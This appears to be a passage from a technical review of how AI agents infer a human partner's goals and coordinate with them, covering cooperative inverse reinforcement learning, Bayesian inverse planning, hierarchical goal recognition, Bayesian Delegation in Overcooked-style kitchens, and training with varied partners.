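Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human (here the partner) and a robot (here the observer). Both receive the human's reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a prior over its possible values. Both players see the state and each other's actions. Because they share this reward, the robot benefits from learning θ, and the human benefits from making θ easy to learn.

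In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. The most valuable pair the human can make is two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the human values them about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1 for a loss of 0.02 on the first two items.

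If the human makes one of each, the two agents make 51 of each in total, worth 51 whatever θ is. If the human makes two staples, they make 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ). In the best joint strategy, the human therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. An efficient human who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watches someone steer across a grid and infers which places the person values. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator visited the grid's two valuable areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot inferred the rewards more accurately and behaved better after instructive demonstrations than after efficient ones.

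CIRL games are easier to solve than cooperative games in which both players have private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that each CIRL game reduces to a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which a single agent can't see the whole state and keeps a probability for each possibility. There are optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to solve these games with exponentially less computation. The method also works when the human is not fully rational. In the larger problems it made solvable, the human still taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

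The optimal strategies assume that the two players can coordinate before the human learns θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider infeasible in practice. Without that coordination, a robot can mistake the human's efficient action for teaching. Suppose θ is 0.47 and the human, who isn't thinking about the robot, makes two staples. A robot that expects a teacher will conclude that θ is below 0.446, ruling out the true value.

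### Partners with beliefs of their own

In CIRL, only the partner's reward is hidden. Real partners may also have false beliefs about the world or about the observer. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends POMDPs to such partners. In an interactive POMDP, the state includes both the physical situation and a model of what the other agent wants, can do and believes. The observer keeps a probability for each combination of situation and model, and updates these probabilities after each observation.

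Suppose someone has swapped the board and the rack, and the observer thinks there is an even chance that the partner doesn't know about the swap. The partner steps towards the board's new position. A partner who wants the board and knows about the swap would probably do this, but so would a partner who wants the rack and doesn't know. The posterior for the board therefore stays at 0.5, and the observer should wait. An observer that assumed its partner knew the layout would calculate a posterior of 0.881 for the board and prepare vegetables.

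The partner's beliefs may include beliefs about the observer, which may include beliefs about the partner, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress by giving each model a level. A level-0 agent treats the other agent's actions as part of the environment. A level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent. Each further level adds a layer, and the number of nested models to track grows quickly. Unlike CIRL, the framework doesn't require the agents to share a reward, so it also covers mixed-motive tasks.

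An agent's reward can depend on other agents. For example, a helper's reward could rise when another agent succeeds, while a hinderer's falls. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses inverse planning in multi-agent MDPs to model how people recognise such social goals, as when one agent helps another up a hill or stops it from getting there.

### Recent systems

*ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse planning to two agents who work side by side on separate goals. The program watches both agents and occasionally suggests how one could help the other, for example by passing a tomato over the counter. It infers a probability for each agent's possible goals, then simulates how many steps the two would need with and without each possible suggestion, and averages the steps saved over the inferred goals. It sends the best suggestion only if the expected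 saving is large enough and the agent seems unlikely to take the suggested action anyway.

ProToM was tested in a grid game with locked doors and keys, and in a version of Overcooked where agents can't see into other rooms. In Overcooked, it also keeps five guesses about what each agent believes the unseen rooms contain. With simulated agents, every pair it advised finished both tasks in both games. Compared with pairs that got no advice, they needed about a third fewer steps in the door game and less than half as many in Overcooked. OpenAI's o3, the best of the language models tried as advisers in the door game, reduced steps by about 14%. ProToM typically sent less than one message per episode.

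Nine pairs of people then played the Overcooked version. Every pair finished its tasks with ProToM's advice, but pairs finished in only two-thirds of trials with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o's advice also made players slower than they were with no adviser. Bortoletto and colleagues had to leave out stronger reasoning models because o3 took 49 seconds per game step on average. ProToM had a considerable advantage in the simulations because it had a planner for the game, a list of possible goals that included the true ones, and a correct assumption that agents would follow its advice. The models it beat are also more than a year old.

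Ordinary inverse planning requires someone to write a model of each situation by hand. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a language model do this instead. It proposes which hidden variables matter, such as a goal or a belief, lists a few possible values for each and estimates the probabilities that connect them. If the answer is still uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or an earlier time step, as long as the gain in certainty outweighs a penalty for complexity. In one test story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague secretly swaps it for almond milk. AutoToM's first model gave each possible belief of the barista's a probability of 0.5. The enlarged model gave 0.9 to the correct answer, that she still believes the pitcher holds oat milk.

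AutoToM averaged 82% on five tests of reasoning about mental states, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it used, and 74% for the best reasoning model in the comparison. In a simulated household, a helper that used AutoToM to infer what someone was doing sped up the work by 28%. The speedup was 7% when the helper used GPT-4o's inferences and 6% when it guessed goals at random. AutoToM's advantage depended on the task. On mazes from Baker and colleagues' 2009 study, its judgements had a correlation of 0.93 with people's, compared with 0.97 for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. For judgements about the beliefs of an agent that couldn't see everything in the maze, the correlation was 0.73 for AutoToM and only 0.03 for o3-mini.

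AutoToM calls a language model many times for each inference, which is slow for live assistance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small model to produce the answer in one pass. During training, the model sees someone's actions and writes down several hypotheses about their goals and beliefs, with a probability qᵢ for each. A planner or another language model estimates how likely the actions would be under each hypothesis mᵢ, and the model receives the score:

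Σᵢ qᵢ · [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ · log qᵢ

The first sum favours hypotheses that explain the actions and were plausible beforehand. The second discourages the model from putting all the probability on one hypothesis. For a given list of hypotheses, the score is highest when the probabilities match those from Bayes' rule. After one step in the corridor, for example, a model that gives the board a probability of 0.881 scores −0.69, while one that is certain of the board scores −0.82. Training doesn't require anyone to label the true goals. In a grid world and a simulated household, the trained models were faster and more accurate than methods that do explicit inverse planning at every step.

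A language model can also replace the planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each knew only how the structure should look from their own side. For every view the person might have, the robot's language model predicted the person's actions, compared the prediction with what the person had done, and updated the robot's belief about which view they had. The robot needed fewer steps with this inference than without it, and people trusted it more. The study was a pilot with only five participants.

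### One behaviour, many rewards

The main objection to the state-based approach is that behaviour doesn't determine the reward behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this holds even if the partner is perfectly rational and the observer knows its whole policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything the partner does. Less trivial rewards are just as hard to tell apart. A partner who walks from the middle of the corridor to the board might value the board at 10 and the rack at 9, or the board at 10 and the rack at 0. The difference matters if someone else is using the board, because only the first partner would be nearly as happy with the rack. Ng and Russell chose among the possible rewards with a rule of thumb, preferring those that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide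 margin.

The problem is worse if the partner may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, by which they mean whatever process turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy. For any reward at all, there is some planner that turns it into that policy. A partner who always walks to the board could be:

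- a competent agent that wants to be at the board;
- an agent that wants to avoid the board and always does the opposite of what would serve it;
- an agent that wants nothing and walks that way by habit.

More observations of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three predict the same steps. The noisy-rational rule has the same ambiguity, since reversing the signs of both β and Q leaves every probability unchanged.

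Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't identify the right explanation by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies both the planner and the reward. Any such program can also generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But the three explanations above all have versions that are hardly longer than that. For example, the reward can be 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, with a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This "competent" agent wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake. A realistic account of a person would have to specify which actions are mistakes, so it would probably be longer, and simplicity gives no reason to prefer it.

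An observer that only needs to stay out of its partner's way can ignore this problem as long as the situation stays the same, because all the explanations predict the same movements. An observer that wants to help needs to tell the explanations apart, because it should make the board available to a competent partner but steer a partner that always defeats its own purposes away from it.

### What narrows the set

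Defenders of the approach reply that an observer can usually assume something about its partner. If it can assume that the partner follows the noisy-rational rule with a known positive β, it can learn from the partner's mistakes, because the log of the ratio between the frequencies of two actions equals β times the difference between their values. At β = 1, a partner who sets off towards the board 88% of the time reveals that this step is worth 2 more than the alternative. A partner who never made mistakes would reveal only that the step is worth more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a related effect in their grid experiment, where the robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and too many rewards predicted the same path when it expected perfection. Assuming the wrong value of β can also cause errors.

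Observing the partner in different situations also helps. If the partner in the corridor starts one cell from the rack and still walks nine cells to the board, a rational observer can conclude that it values the board at least 8 more than the rack. In Baker and colleagues' third experiment, people became surer of a subgoal when an agent passed through the same place from several starting points, and when the detour was longer. Baker and colleagues accept that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, since a long enough list of subgoals will fit any path. They therefore give complicated goals a lower prior, so a subgoal is worth adding only if it explains enough of the path.

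An observer that takes part in the task can help create informative situations instead of only waiting for them. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) proves that some environments are ideal for learning a partner's reward while acting alongside it. According to *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), earlier research has clarified when goals can be identified in structured settings.

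These replies don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which is about what follows from behaviour and simplicity alone. They add an assumption about how the partner plans or what it is likely to want. It is reasonable to assume that most partners tend to move towards what they want, but assumptions about what they want are riskier. In its household tests, MindZero can draw on a prior that gives a low probability to goals such as putting food in the dishwasher. This rules out many absurd explanations, but it would also make the observer slow to understand someone who steams salmon in the dishwasher.

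## Goals as task hierarchies

Someone making a salad chops a tomato, walks to the plate rack and comes back with a plate. In the hierarchical tradition, an observer treats these actions as parts of a single task and tries to infer which subtask is under way and which task it serves. An observer that represents goals as places would instead see two goals, first the chopping board and then the rack. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* that people understand each other hierarchically. Someone sharing a kitchen usually thinks of the other cook as making soup or dessert, without tracking every movement.

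Suppose the partner in the corridor has reached the board and is chopping a tomato. It will need a plate next if it is making a salad, and a pot if it is making soup. The observer can wash lettuce for a salad or heat the pot for soup. As before, it scores 10 for the right preparation, 0 for the wrong one and 7 for waiting. The observer is certain about the subtask, but if the two dishes are equally likely, either preparation scores only 5 on average, less than the 7 for waiting. Watching the partner may not help for a while. If the pot is in the middle of the corridor, on the way to the rack, the partner's first five steps from the board are the same for either dish.

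### Task networks and plan libraries

The most widely used formalism of this kind is the hierarchical task network (HTN), which has two kinds of task. A primitive task is a single action, as in STRIPS. A compound task, such as "make a salad", has to be broken down into subtasks. A method describes one way to do this by listing the subtasks and any constraints on their order. For example, a method for making a salad might require the cook to chop a tomato and fetch a plate, in either order, and then put the tomato on the plate. A compound task can have several methods, and its subtasks can themselves be compound.

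An HTN planner starts with one or more tasks and keeps replacing compound tasks with the subtasks from one of their methods. It stops when only actions remain and the agent can perform them in some permitted order. It can't add an action that no method calls for. An HTN goal is therefore a task to carry out, and the methods restrict how the agent may do so, whereas a STRIPS goal restricts only the final state.

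*Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues) gives a medical example of why this is useful. Doctors may know that a treatment works but find it difficult to model why. They can still write the treatment down as a method. HTNs can also express some patterns of behaviour that STRIPS can't.

Plan libraries often store plans as trees of subtasks too. Zhang and colleagues point out that library-based recognisers lack a full account of what each action requires and changes. Such a recogniser may attribute to the partner a plan that would not work in the current kitchen.

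### From libraries to planners

According to *Automatic Generation of Plan Libraries for Plan Recognition Performance Evaluation*, Kautz and Allen developed one of the first logical formalisations of plan recognition, which provided the framework for much of the later work. Their 1986 method considers all the plans that could include the observed actions and infers what these plans have in common. In the corridor, the observer could conclude that the partner is making a dish with fresh tomato, without choosing between salad and soup, but it would not learn which is more likely.

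Geib and Goldman's PHATT (2009) adds probabilities. It processes a partner's actions in order, much as a parser processes the words of a sentence, and builds partial task trees that account for everything the partner has done so far. Each set of trees is one possible explanation, and the probability of a goal depends on the explanations that include it. PHATT can follow a partner who switches between several tasks.

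In 2018, Höller and colleagues showed how to recognise hierarchical goals with an ordinary HTN planner. They add a new task at the top of the hierarchy, which the planner can break down into any one of the candidate goals. As in Ramírez and Geffner's first method, markers force the plan to include the observed actions in the right order. The planner then looks for a single plan, and the inferred goal is the candidate that the new task breaks down into in that plan. One run covers every candidate, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's methods need two runs for each.

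Höller and colleagues tested this in two domains. In Kitchen, a cook prepares a meal of up to three courses, with more than 1,000 possible combinations. Monroe involves responding to emergencies such as blocked roads, and its test set contains nearly 2,000 distinct goals. The planner found a plan for 99% of the Kitchen problems, with a median of 3.7 seconds, and for 84% of the Monroe problems, with a median of 43 seconds. When the observer missed a fifth of the actions, the success rates fell to 85% and 61%.

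The tests also exposed a goal that no observer could reliably recognise. One Monroe task is to provide a particular person with heat. A method for this is to set up an electricity supply at that person's location and then turn on the heating. The person doesn't appear in either subtask, so if several people are there, the agent behaves the same way whichever of them it wants to help. A hierarchy that works well for planning can therefore still leave an observer unable to tell goals apart.

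### A probability for each task

Höller and colleagues' planner returns only one goal and tends to favour short plans. Zhang and colleagues replace this single answer with a posterior. They model the partner's behaviour in three stages:

1. The partner breaks its task down into actions. When a task has several methods, the partner chooses method m with a probability proportional to exp(−β · c(m)), where c(m) is a cost such as the number of subtasks.
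2. The partner puts the actions in order. At each step, it chooses at random among the remaining actions that it can currently perform.
3. The observer sees some or all of the actions completed so far, but doesn't know how much of the plan is left.

The likelihood of the observations o for a task g is a sum over every set of actions N that the partner could choose and every order π in which it could perform them:

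P(o | g) = Σ P(N | g) · P(π | N) · P(o | π)

(They also correct for choices that lead to a dead end.)

Suppose the partner can make soup in two ways. It can chop a tomato, add it to the pot and heat it, or pour a tin of soup into the pot and heat that. If β = 1 and the cost of a method is its number of subtasks, the partner uses a fresh tomato with probability 0.27 and a tin with probability 0.73. The salad has only the method described above, in which the partner is equally likely to start by chopping the tomato or fetching the plate. Finally, assume that every amount of progress is equally likely, so a partner with a three-action plan has completed exactly one action with probability 0.25.

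The observer has seen the partner chop a tomato and nothing else. The likelihood is 1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the salad and 0.27 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.067 for the soup. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the salad is 0.65. Washing lettuce has an expected value of 6.5 points, so the observer should wait.

There are usually too many plans to add up, so Zhang and colleagues approximate. For each task, they divide the probability of the best plan that fits the observations by the probability of the best plan overall. In the example, this gives 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25 for the salad and 0.067 / 0.73 = 0.092 for the soup. The posterior for the salad rises to 0.73, so the observer now washes lettuce. The approximation is wrong here because it compares the salad only with its single best ordering, which cancels the effect of half of all salads starting with the plate.

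Comparing each plan with the best one corrects a fault in the older recogniser. If the salad took one more action, Höller and colleagues' planner would tend to return soup, because soup from a fresh tomato would be the shortest plan that includes the chopping. It would not account for the fact that a cook who wanted soup would probably have opened the tin.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two recognisers in the Kitchen domain. The table shows how often each one's top guess was the correct meal.

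| Share of plan completed | Three-stage, all actions seen | Older, all actions seen | Three-stage, a fifth missed | Older, a fifth missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 21.8% | 22.0% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.5% | 66.0% | 86.0% |

The three-stage model did better than the older recogniser early on when the observer saw everything, and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the test plans, which came from planners that look for low-cost plans, which suits the older recogniser. They emphasise that the correct meal was usually among their model's top three guesses, as it was 97% of the time after 60% of a fully observed plan. But this compares three guesses with the older recogniser's one. The new model also took 24 seconds per problem on average, against 5 for the older one.

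To save time, the model calculates probabilities for only five candidate meals. After a fifth of a fully observed plan, the correct meal was among the five in 22% of cases. In the rest, the model assigned all the probability to wrong meals. An observer that used these probabilities to decide whether to act would need to reserve some probability for meals outside the five.

A recogniser that relies on a task hierarchy can also mistake an irrelevant action for evidence of an extra goal. Zhang and colleagues took a problem in which the cook was making spaghetti carbonara and inserted a step where the cook added milk to another pot. The older recogniser inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the inserted step was instead adding spaghetti to a third pot, it found no explanation. The three-stage model can treat such actions as unrelated to the task, so each one lowers the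 task's likelihood without ruling it out. This requires a planner that can insert actions from outside the hierarchy, which Zhang and colleagues didn't have, so they could show only that the older recogniser fails in these cases.

### Who is doing which subtask

These recognisers watch the kitchen from outside. An observer that is also cooking has to infer its partner's subtask and choose its own. In *Too Many Cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) present an algorithm for this, Bayesian Delegation. They tested it in their own grid kitchens, inspired by *Overcooked*, where agents chop food at a knife station, plate it and deliver it. The agents can't communicate or hand things directly to each other, but they can leave objects on counters. Every subtask involves bringing two objects together, such as a tomato and a knife.

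The algorithm considers every possible allocation of agents to subtasks. With two agents and two subtasks there are four, because both agents may work on the same one. An allocation has a prior of zero if it includes a subtask that nobody can start yet. Among the others, the prior is higher for subtasks that the agents can finish sooner. Each agent then updates its belief about the allocation A from the history H of everyone's actions:

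P(A | H) ∝ P(A) · Π P(aᵢ | s, Tᵢ)

The product runs over every agent i and time step. Tᵢ is agent i's subtask under allocation A, and the noisy-rational rule, with β = 1.3, gives the probability of the agent's action aᵢ in state s. Each agent infers even its own subtask from its visible actions, not from its private knowledge of what it was trying to do, so all the agents work from the same evidence.

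At each step, an agent adopts the most probable allocation and plans its part. If its partner has a different subtask, the agent predicts the partner's movements using a simple model in which the partner expects everyone else to stand still, then plans around them. If they share a subtask, the agent computes a joint plan as if a central planner controlled both of them, then carries out its own half. This lets agents discover for themselves that passing a tomato across a counter is faster than walking around it.

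Wu and colleagues combined three recipes with three kitchens. One kitchen is open, another has a narrow gap between its two halves, and the third is completely divided, so that the cooks have to pass things across. They compared Bayesian Delegation with four alternatives:

- Uniform Priors starts with equal probabilities for all the valid allocations, then updates them.
- Fixed Beliefs starts with the same prior as Bayesian Delegation but never updates it.
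- Divide and Conquer never assigns two agents to one subtask.
- Greedy takes whichever subtask it can finish fastest and ignores what the others are working on.

The table shows averages over the nine combinations for teams whose agents all used the same algorithm. A run ended after 100 steps if the agents hadn't delivered the dish. A shuffle is an action that undoes the previous one, such as putting something back right after picking it up.

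| Algorithm | Steps, two agents | Subtasks completed | Shuffles | Steps, three agents | Subtasks completed | Shuffles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 | 96% | 1.6 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 | 91% | 5.0 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 | 92% | 1.6 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 | 67% | 4.9 |
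| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 | 62% | 12.0 |

Bayesian Delegation was the fastest method in both team sizes, but in two-agent teams, watching the partner contributed little to its speed. Fixed Beliefs, which doesn't learn from behaviour, needed only about two more steps, a difference roughly as large as its uncertainty. The sensible prior helped much more, saving 15 steps compared with Uniform Priors. In three-agent teams, updating beliefs from behaviour saved about seven steps.

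Averages over all nine combinations hide the cases where updating is most useful. In the completely divided kitchen, neither cook can make a salad alone, and both have to settle on the same one of three orders for combining the chopped tomato, chopped lettuce and plate. Cooks who don't update their beliefs recover from a mismatch only by luck, and often get stuck with each holding an object that the other needs. Divide and Conquer and Greedy fail in this kitchen because they can't represent two cooks working on one subtask.

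Bayesian Delegation also worked well with unfamiliar partners. Agents using Uniform Priors, Divide and Conquer or Greedy all performed better with a Bayesian Delegation partner than with a copy of themselves. In another experiment, 60 people watched short scenes of two cooks and judged who was working on what. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements more closely than the alternatives did, although Wu and colleagues had chosen β to fit these judgements. In one ambiguous scene, a cook moved to put a chopped tomato on the counter, either to pass it to the other cook for plating or to free its hands to chop the lettuce. The model's prior differed from people's initial guesses, but the model reached the right answer by the end of the scene.

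All the agents in these experiments know the recipe, so they can be wrong about who is chopping the tomato but not about whether it is for a salad or a soup. Wu and colleagues also report that an agent can't tell when it has finished its part of a shared subtask. A cook who has passed the lettuce across the divider should move on to something else, but the algorithm treats the subtask as unfinished until the other cook has chopped the lettuce.

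### Team tasks in STEAM

An agent can avoid some of these problems if its hierarchy specifies what each member contributes to a shared task. Tambe added this information to the simulated helicopter pilots, whose task hierarchies had originally described only their own activities. The whole company took part in attacking the enemy, but a pilot's original hierarchy didn't record that this was a team task or who was involved.

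This contributed to failures such as the company waiting indefinitely for its crashed scout. In another exercise, one pilot finished processing its orders first and flew to the battle position without its teammates, who were still at base. In a third, a scout was the only helicopter to reach the holding area. It scouted ahead anyway, then waited for the rest of its company, which no longer existed.

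In STEAM, the hierarchy contains explicit team tasks, which the pilots start only after committing to them together. Each team task specifies how its success depends on the members' roles. It may need every role or only one, and one role may depend on another. For example, in one task a scout inspects the battle position while helicopters wait, and the task needs both roles. If either fails, the pilots can infer that the task has become impossible.

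The team then tries to repair the plan. Each pilot looks for a teammate or subteam with the right abilities and no other critical role, and a suitable candidate can volunteer. If nobody can fill the role, the team abandons the task together. In one of the original failures, the orders had not assigned anyone to scout, so the company waited forever. With STEAM, a subteam took on the role.

To do this, a pilot doesn't need to reconstruct its teammates' plans in detail. It needs to know only whether they intend to carry out their step and are still able to. In the attack exercise, seeing that a helicopter has been destroyed is enough to show that its pilot can't. When a pilot learns that a team task has ended, it tells the others only if

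τ · C > c

where τ is the probability that they don't already know, C is the cost of the resulting confusion and c is the cost of a message. In good visibility, pilots don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, because their teammates can probably see it and a mistake would do little harm. They do report enemy tanks, because a misunderstanding there would be costly even if it is unlikely.

### Who is working with whom

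STEAM's pilots know which team they belong to, but in a mixed-motive task, an observer may also have to infer who is on which team. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) does this with a composable team hierarchy, which describes which agents plan together and which agents they plan around, rather than how a task breaks down into subtasks.

These hierarchies combine two kinds of planning. In joint planning, an agent imagines that a single controller directs its whole team to maximise the team's total reward, and plays its part in that plan. In best response, an agent predicts how the others will behave, treats that behaviour as part of the environment, and plans for itself. The output of one can serve as the input to the other. For example, agent A can assume that B and C are planning jointly and work out its best response to their plan. The observer uses inverse planning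 to calculate a probability for each hierarchy, just as it would for goals.

Shum and colleagues tested this with a hunting game for three players. A hare earns one point for the hunter who catches it. A stag earns 20 points to share, but at least two hunters have to reach it at the same moment. The game ends when anyone catches anything. In one experiment, people watched nine scenes and, before seeing the outcome, judged which hunters were cooperating. The model's judgements had a correlation of 0.90 with theirs. A single move was often enough to reveal a team, but a reversal could overturn the inference. In one scene, A seemed to be following B towards a stag, then turned back for a hare, and the people's and the model's judgements both changed.

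People also predicted the hunters' next moves. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.74, compared with only 0.38 for a version without joint planning, in which each hunter just responds to the others. An observer that can't represent teams is therefore much worse at anticipating behaviour as people do. But the game makes teams fairly easy to see, because hunters who cooperate have to move towards the same place. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that the computation scales poorly to larger groups, and that the hierarchies don't easily capture punishment or dislike.

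### Where the hierarchy comes from

One objection to the hierarchical approach is that someone has to write the hierarchy. In the attack exercise, each of Tambe's pilots needed 1,575 rules. Only 283 belonged to STEAM, and the rest contained knowledge specific to the exercise, much of it from human pilots. STEAM's rules carried over unchanged to a second helicopter exercise, but the pilots needed about 1,000 other rules for it.

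An incomplete hierarchy can cause errors even when the candidate set contains the true task. Suppose the observer in the corridor knows that the partner may want soup, but its only method for making soup uses a tin. When the partner chops a tomato, the observer computes a likelihood of zero for soup, so its posterior for the salad is 1. It washes lettuce and expects 10 points. If the true probability of a salad is 0.65, the observer will average 6.5 points, less than it would get by waiting.

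Designers can reduce this work by deriving the subtasks from a simpler description. For each recipe, Wu and colleagues specify the starting state, the finished dish and the possible high-level actions. A search program then finds all the shortest sequences of these actions that lead from the starting state to the finished dish. They don't have to list every order in which the cooks could assemble a salad, but this method leaves out any partner who habitually takes a longer route. Other algorithms learn task structures from labelled examples of plans, so the examples have to cover what partners do.

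A language model could also draft the methods, as AutoToM uses one to propose a person's possible goals and beliefs. The draft would probably include most common ways to make soup, but not a particular cook's habits. Missing methods would do less harm if the observer allowed for extra actions, as Zhang and colleagues do. An observer without a fresh-tomato method could then treat the chopping as unrelated to the soup, and would consider soup less likely but still possible.

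## Predicting behaviour without a formal goal

An observer usually needs to know its partner's goal only to predict what the partner will do next. In the corridor, the right choice between preparing vegetables and preparing soup depends only on the partner's next actions. Some researchers therefore model the partner's behaviour directly. Modelling a formal goal requires extra assumptions, such as a candidate set, a planner, a value of β or a list of methods, and any of these can be wrong. For example, the observer that knew no method for making soup from fresh tomatoes became certain that its partner was making a salad.

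*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. A driver can predict what someone stepping onto a crosswalk will do without working out where that person is going. Predicting from scripts also avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because an observer that models only the policy doesn't have to choose between the rewards that could explain it.

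### Beliefs about types

A type is a complete hypothesis about how a partner behaves, giving the probability of each action after any history of the interaction. A type can include a goal, but "wanders up and down the corridor" is also a type. Reasoning about types became one of the main approaches to ad hoc teamwork, a challenge Stone and colleagues set out in 2010. The observer keeps a probability for each type and updates it with Bayes' rule, just as it would for a goal. It then estimates how well each of its options would do with each type, weights the results by the types' updated probabilities, and picks the option with the best average. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combined these beliefs with planning several steps ahead. Barrett's PLASTIC algorithm learns from earlier teammates and reuses whatever best fits the new one, so nobody has to write the types by hand.

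Suppose the observer in the corridor considers three types of partner. The first steps towards the board 88% of the time, steps away from it 10% of the time and stands still 2% of the time. The second does the same for the rack. The third is a wanderer that does all three equally often. The observer's priors for the three types are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The partner takes two steps towards the board, reaches the sink, which the observer has never considered, and stops there.

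| After | Board type | Rack type | Wanderer | Expected points for vegetables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 9.6 |
| One pause | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 6.5 |
| Two pauses | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.0 |

Waiting is worth 7 points, so a single pause is enough to make the observer wait. The earlier recogniser, which included only the board and the rack, still gave the board a probability of 0.98 when the partner stopped at the sink. But the observer can infer from the wanderer type only that the other two types fit badly, not that the partner is washing something. If no type fits well, the observer can also become confident in one that fits badly.

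Modelling behaviour directly still requires assumptions. Albrecht and Stone point out that methods differ in whether they let the partner change its behaviour over time and whether they assume the observer knows what the partner bases its decisions on. If the observer doesn't know this and can't reconstruct it from the history, its predictions can be very unreliable.

### Training with varied partners

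An agent can also learn to cooperate without a list of types. In self-play, it trains with copies of itself and learns whatever earns a high score with them. Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that this can prepare an agent badly for playing with people. They recorded about 16 games between humans in each of their five kitchens and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They trained a new agent with one imitator as its partner, then tested it with another, trained on different games, that stood in for a human.

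Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while their partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained with an imitator did far better with the stand-in. With 60 real people, the gap was smaller. The agent trained with an imitator beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by adapting to the self-play agents' habits.

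These failures look like errors about the partner, but they may come partly from training on too few situations. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation, since the imitator was more erratic than a self-play partner and may have exposed the agent to more situations. They thought it unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that it explained much of the problem. They had ten agents play with each other, saved every tenth state, and used the saved states as starting points for more self-play, so no agent ever trained with a different partner. The table shows average scores with and without these extra starting states.

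| Kitchen | Standard, with a copy | Standard, with other agents | Extra states, with a copy | Extra states, with other agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring, scores with unfamiliar partners doubled, though a gap of 71 points remained. A low score with an unfamiliar partner in the original game is therefore weak evidence that an agent has misunderstood its partner, since the agent may never have learned what to do with a plate on an unusual counter.

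Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training a single agent on many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using self-play in randomly generated kitchens. They compared their agent with two methods that vary the partner in a single kitchen. One trains an agent with partners from different stages of learning. The other, called E3T, makes the partner's behaviour partly random and trains a network to predict it. In 100 new kitchens, both methods scored zero, while the agent trained on many kitchens could still cooperate with partners it had never met.

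Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the original kitchens. E3T scored higher than the agent trained on many kitchens, but unlike that agent, it had trained in those two. People still found the multi-kitchen agent more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the multi-kitchen agent sometimes lost points by adapting to people who were playing badly.

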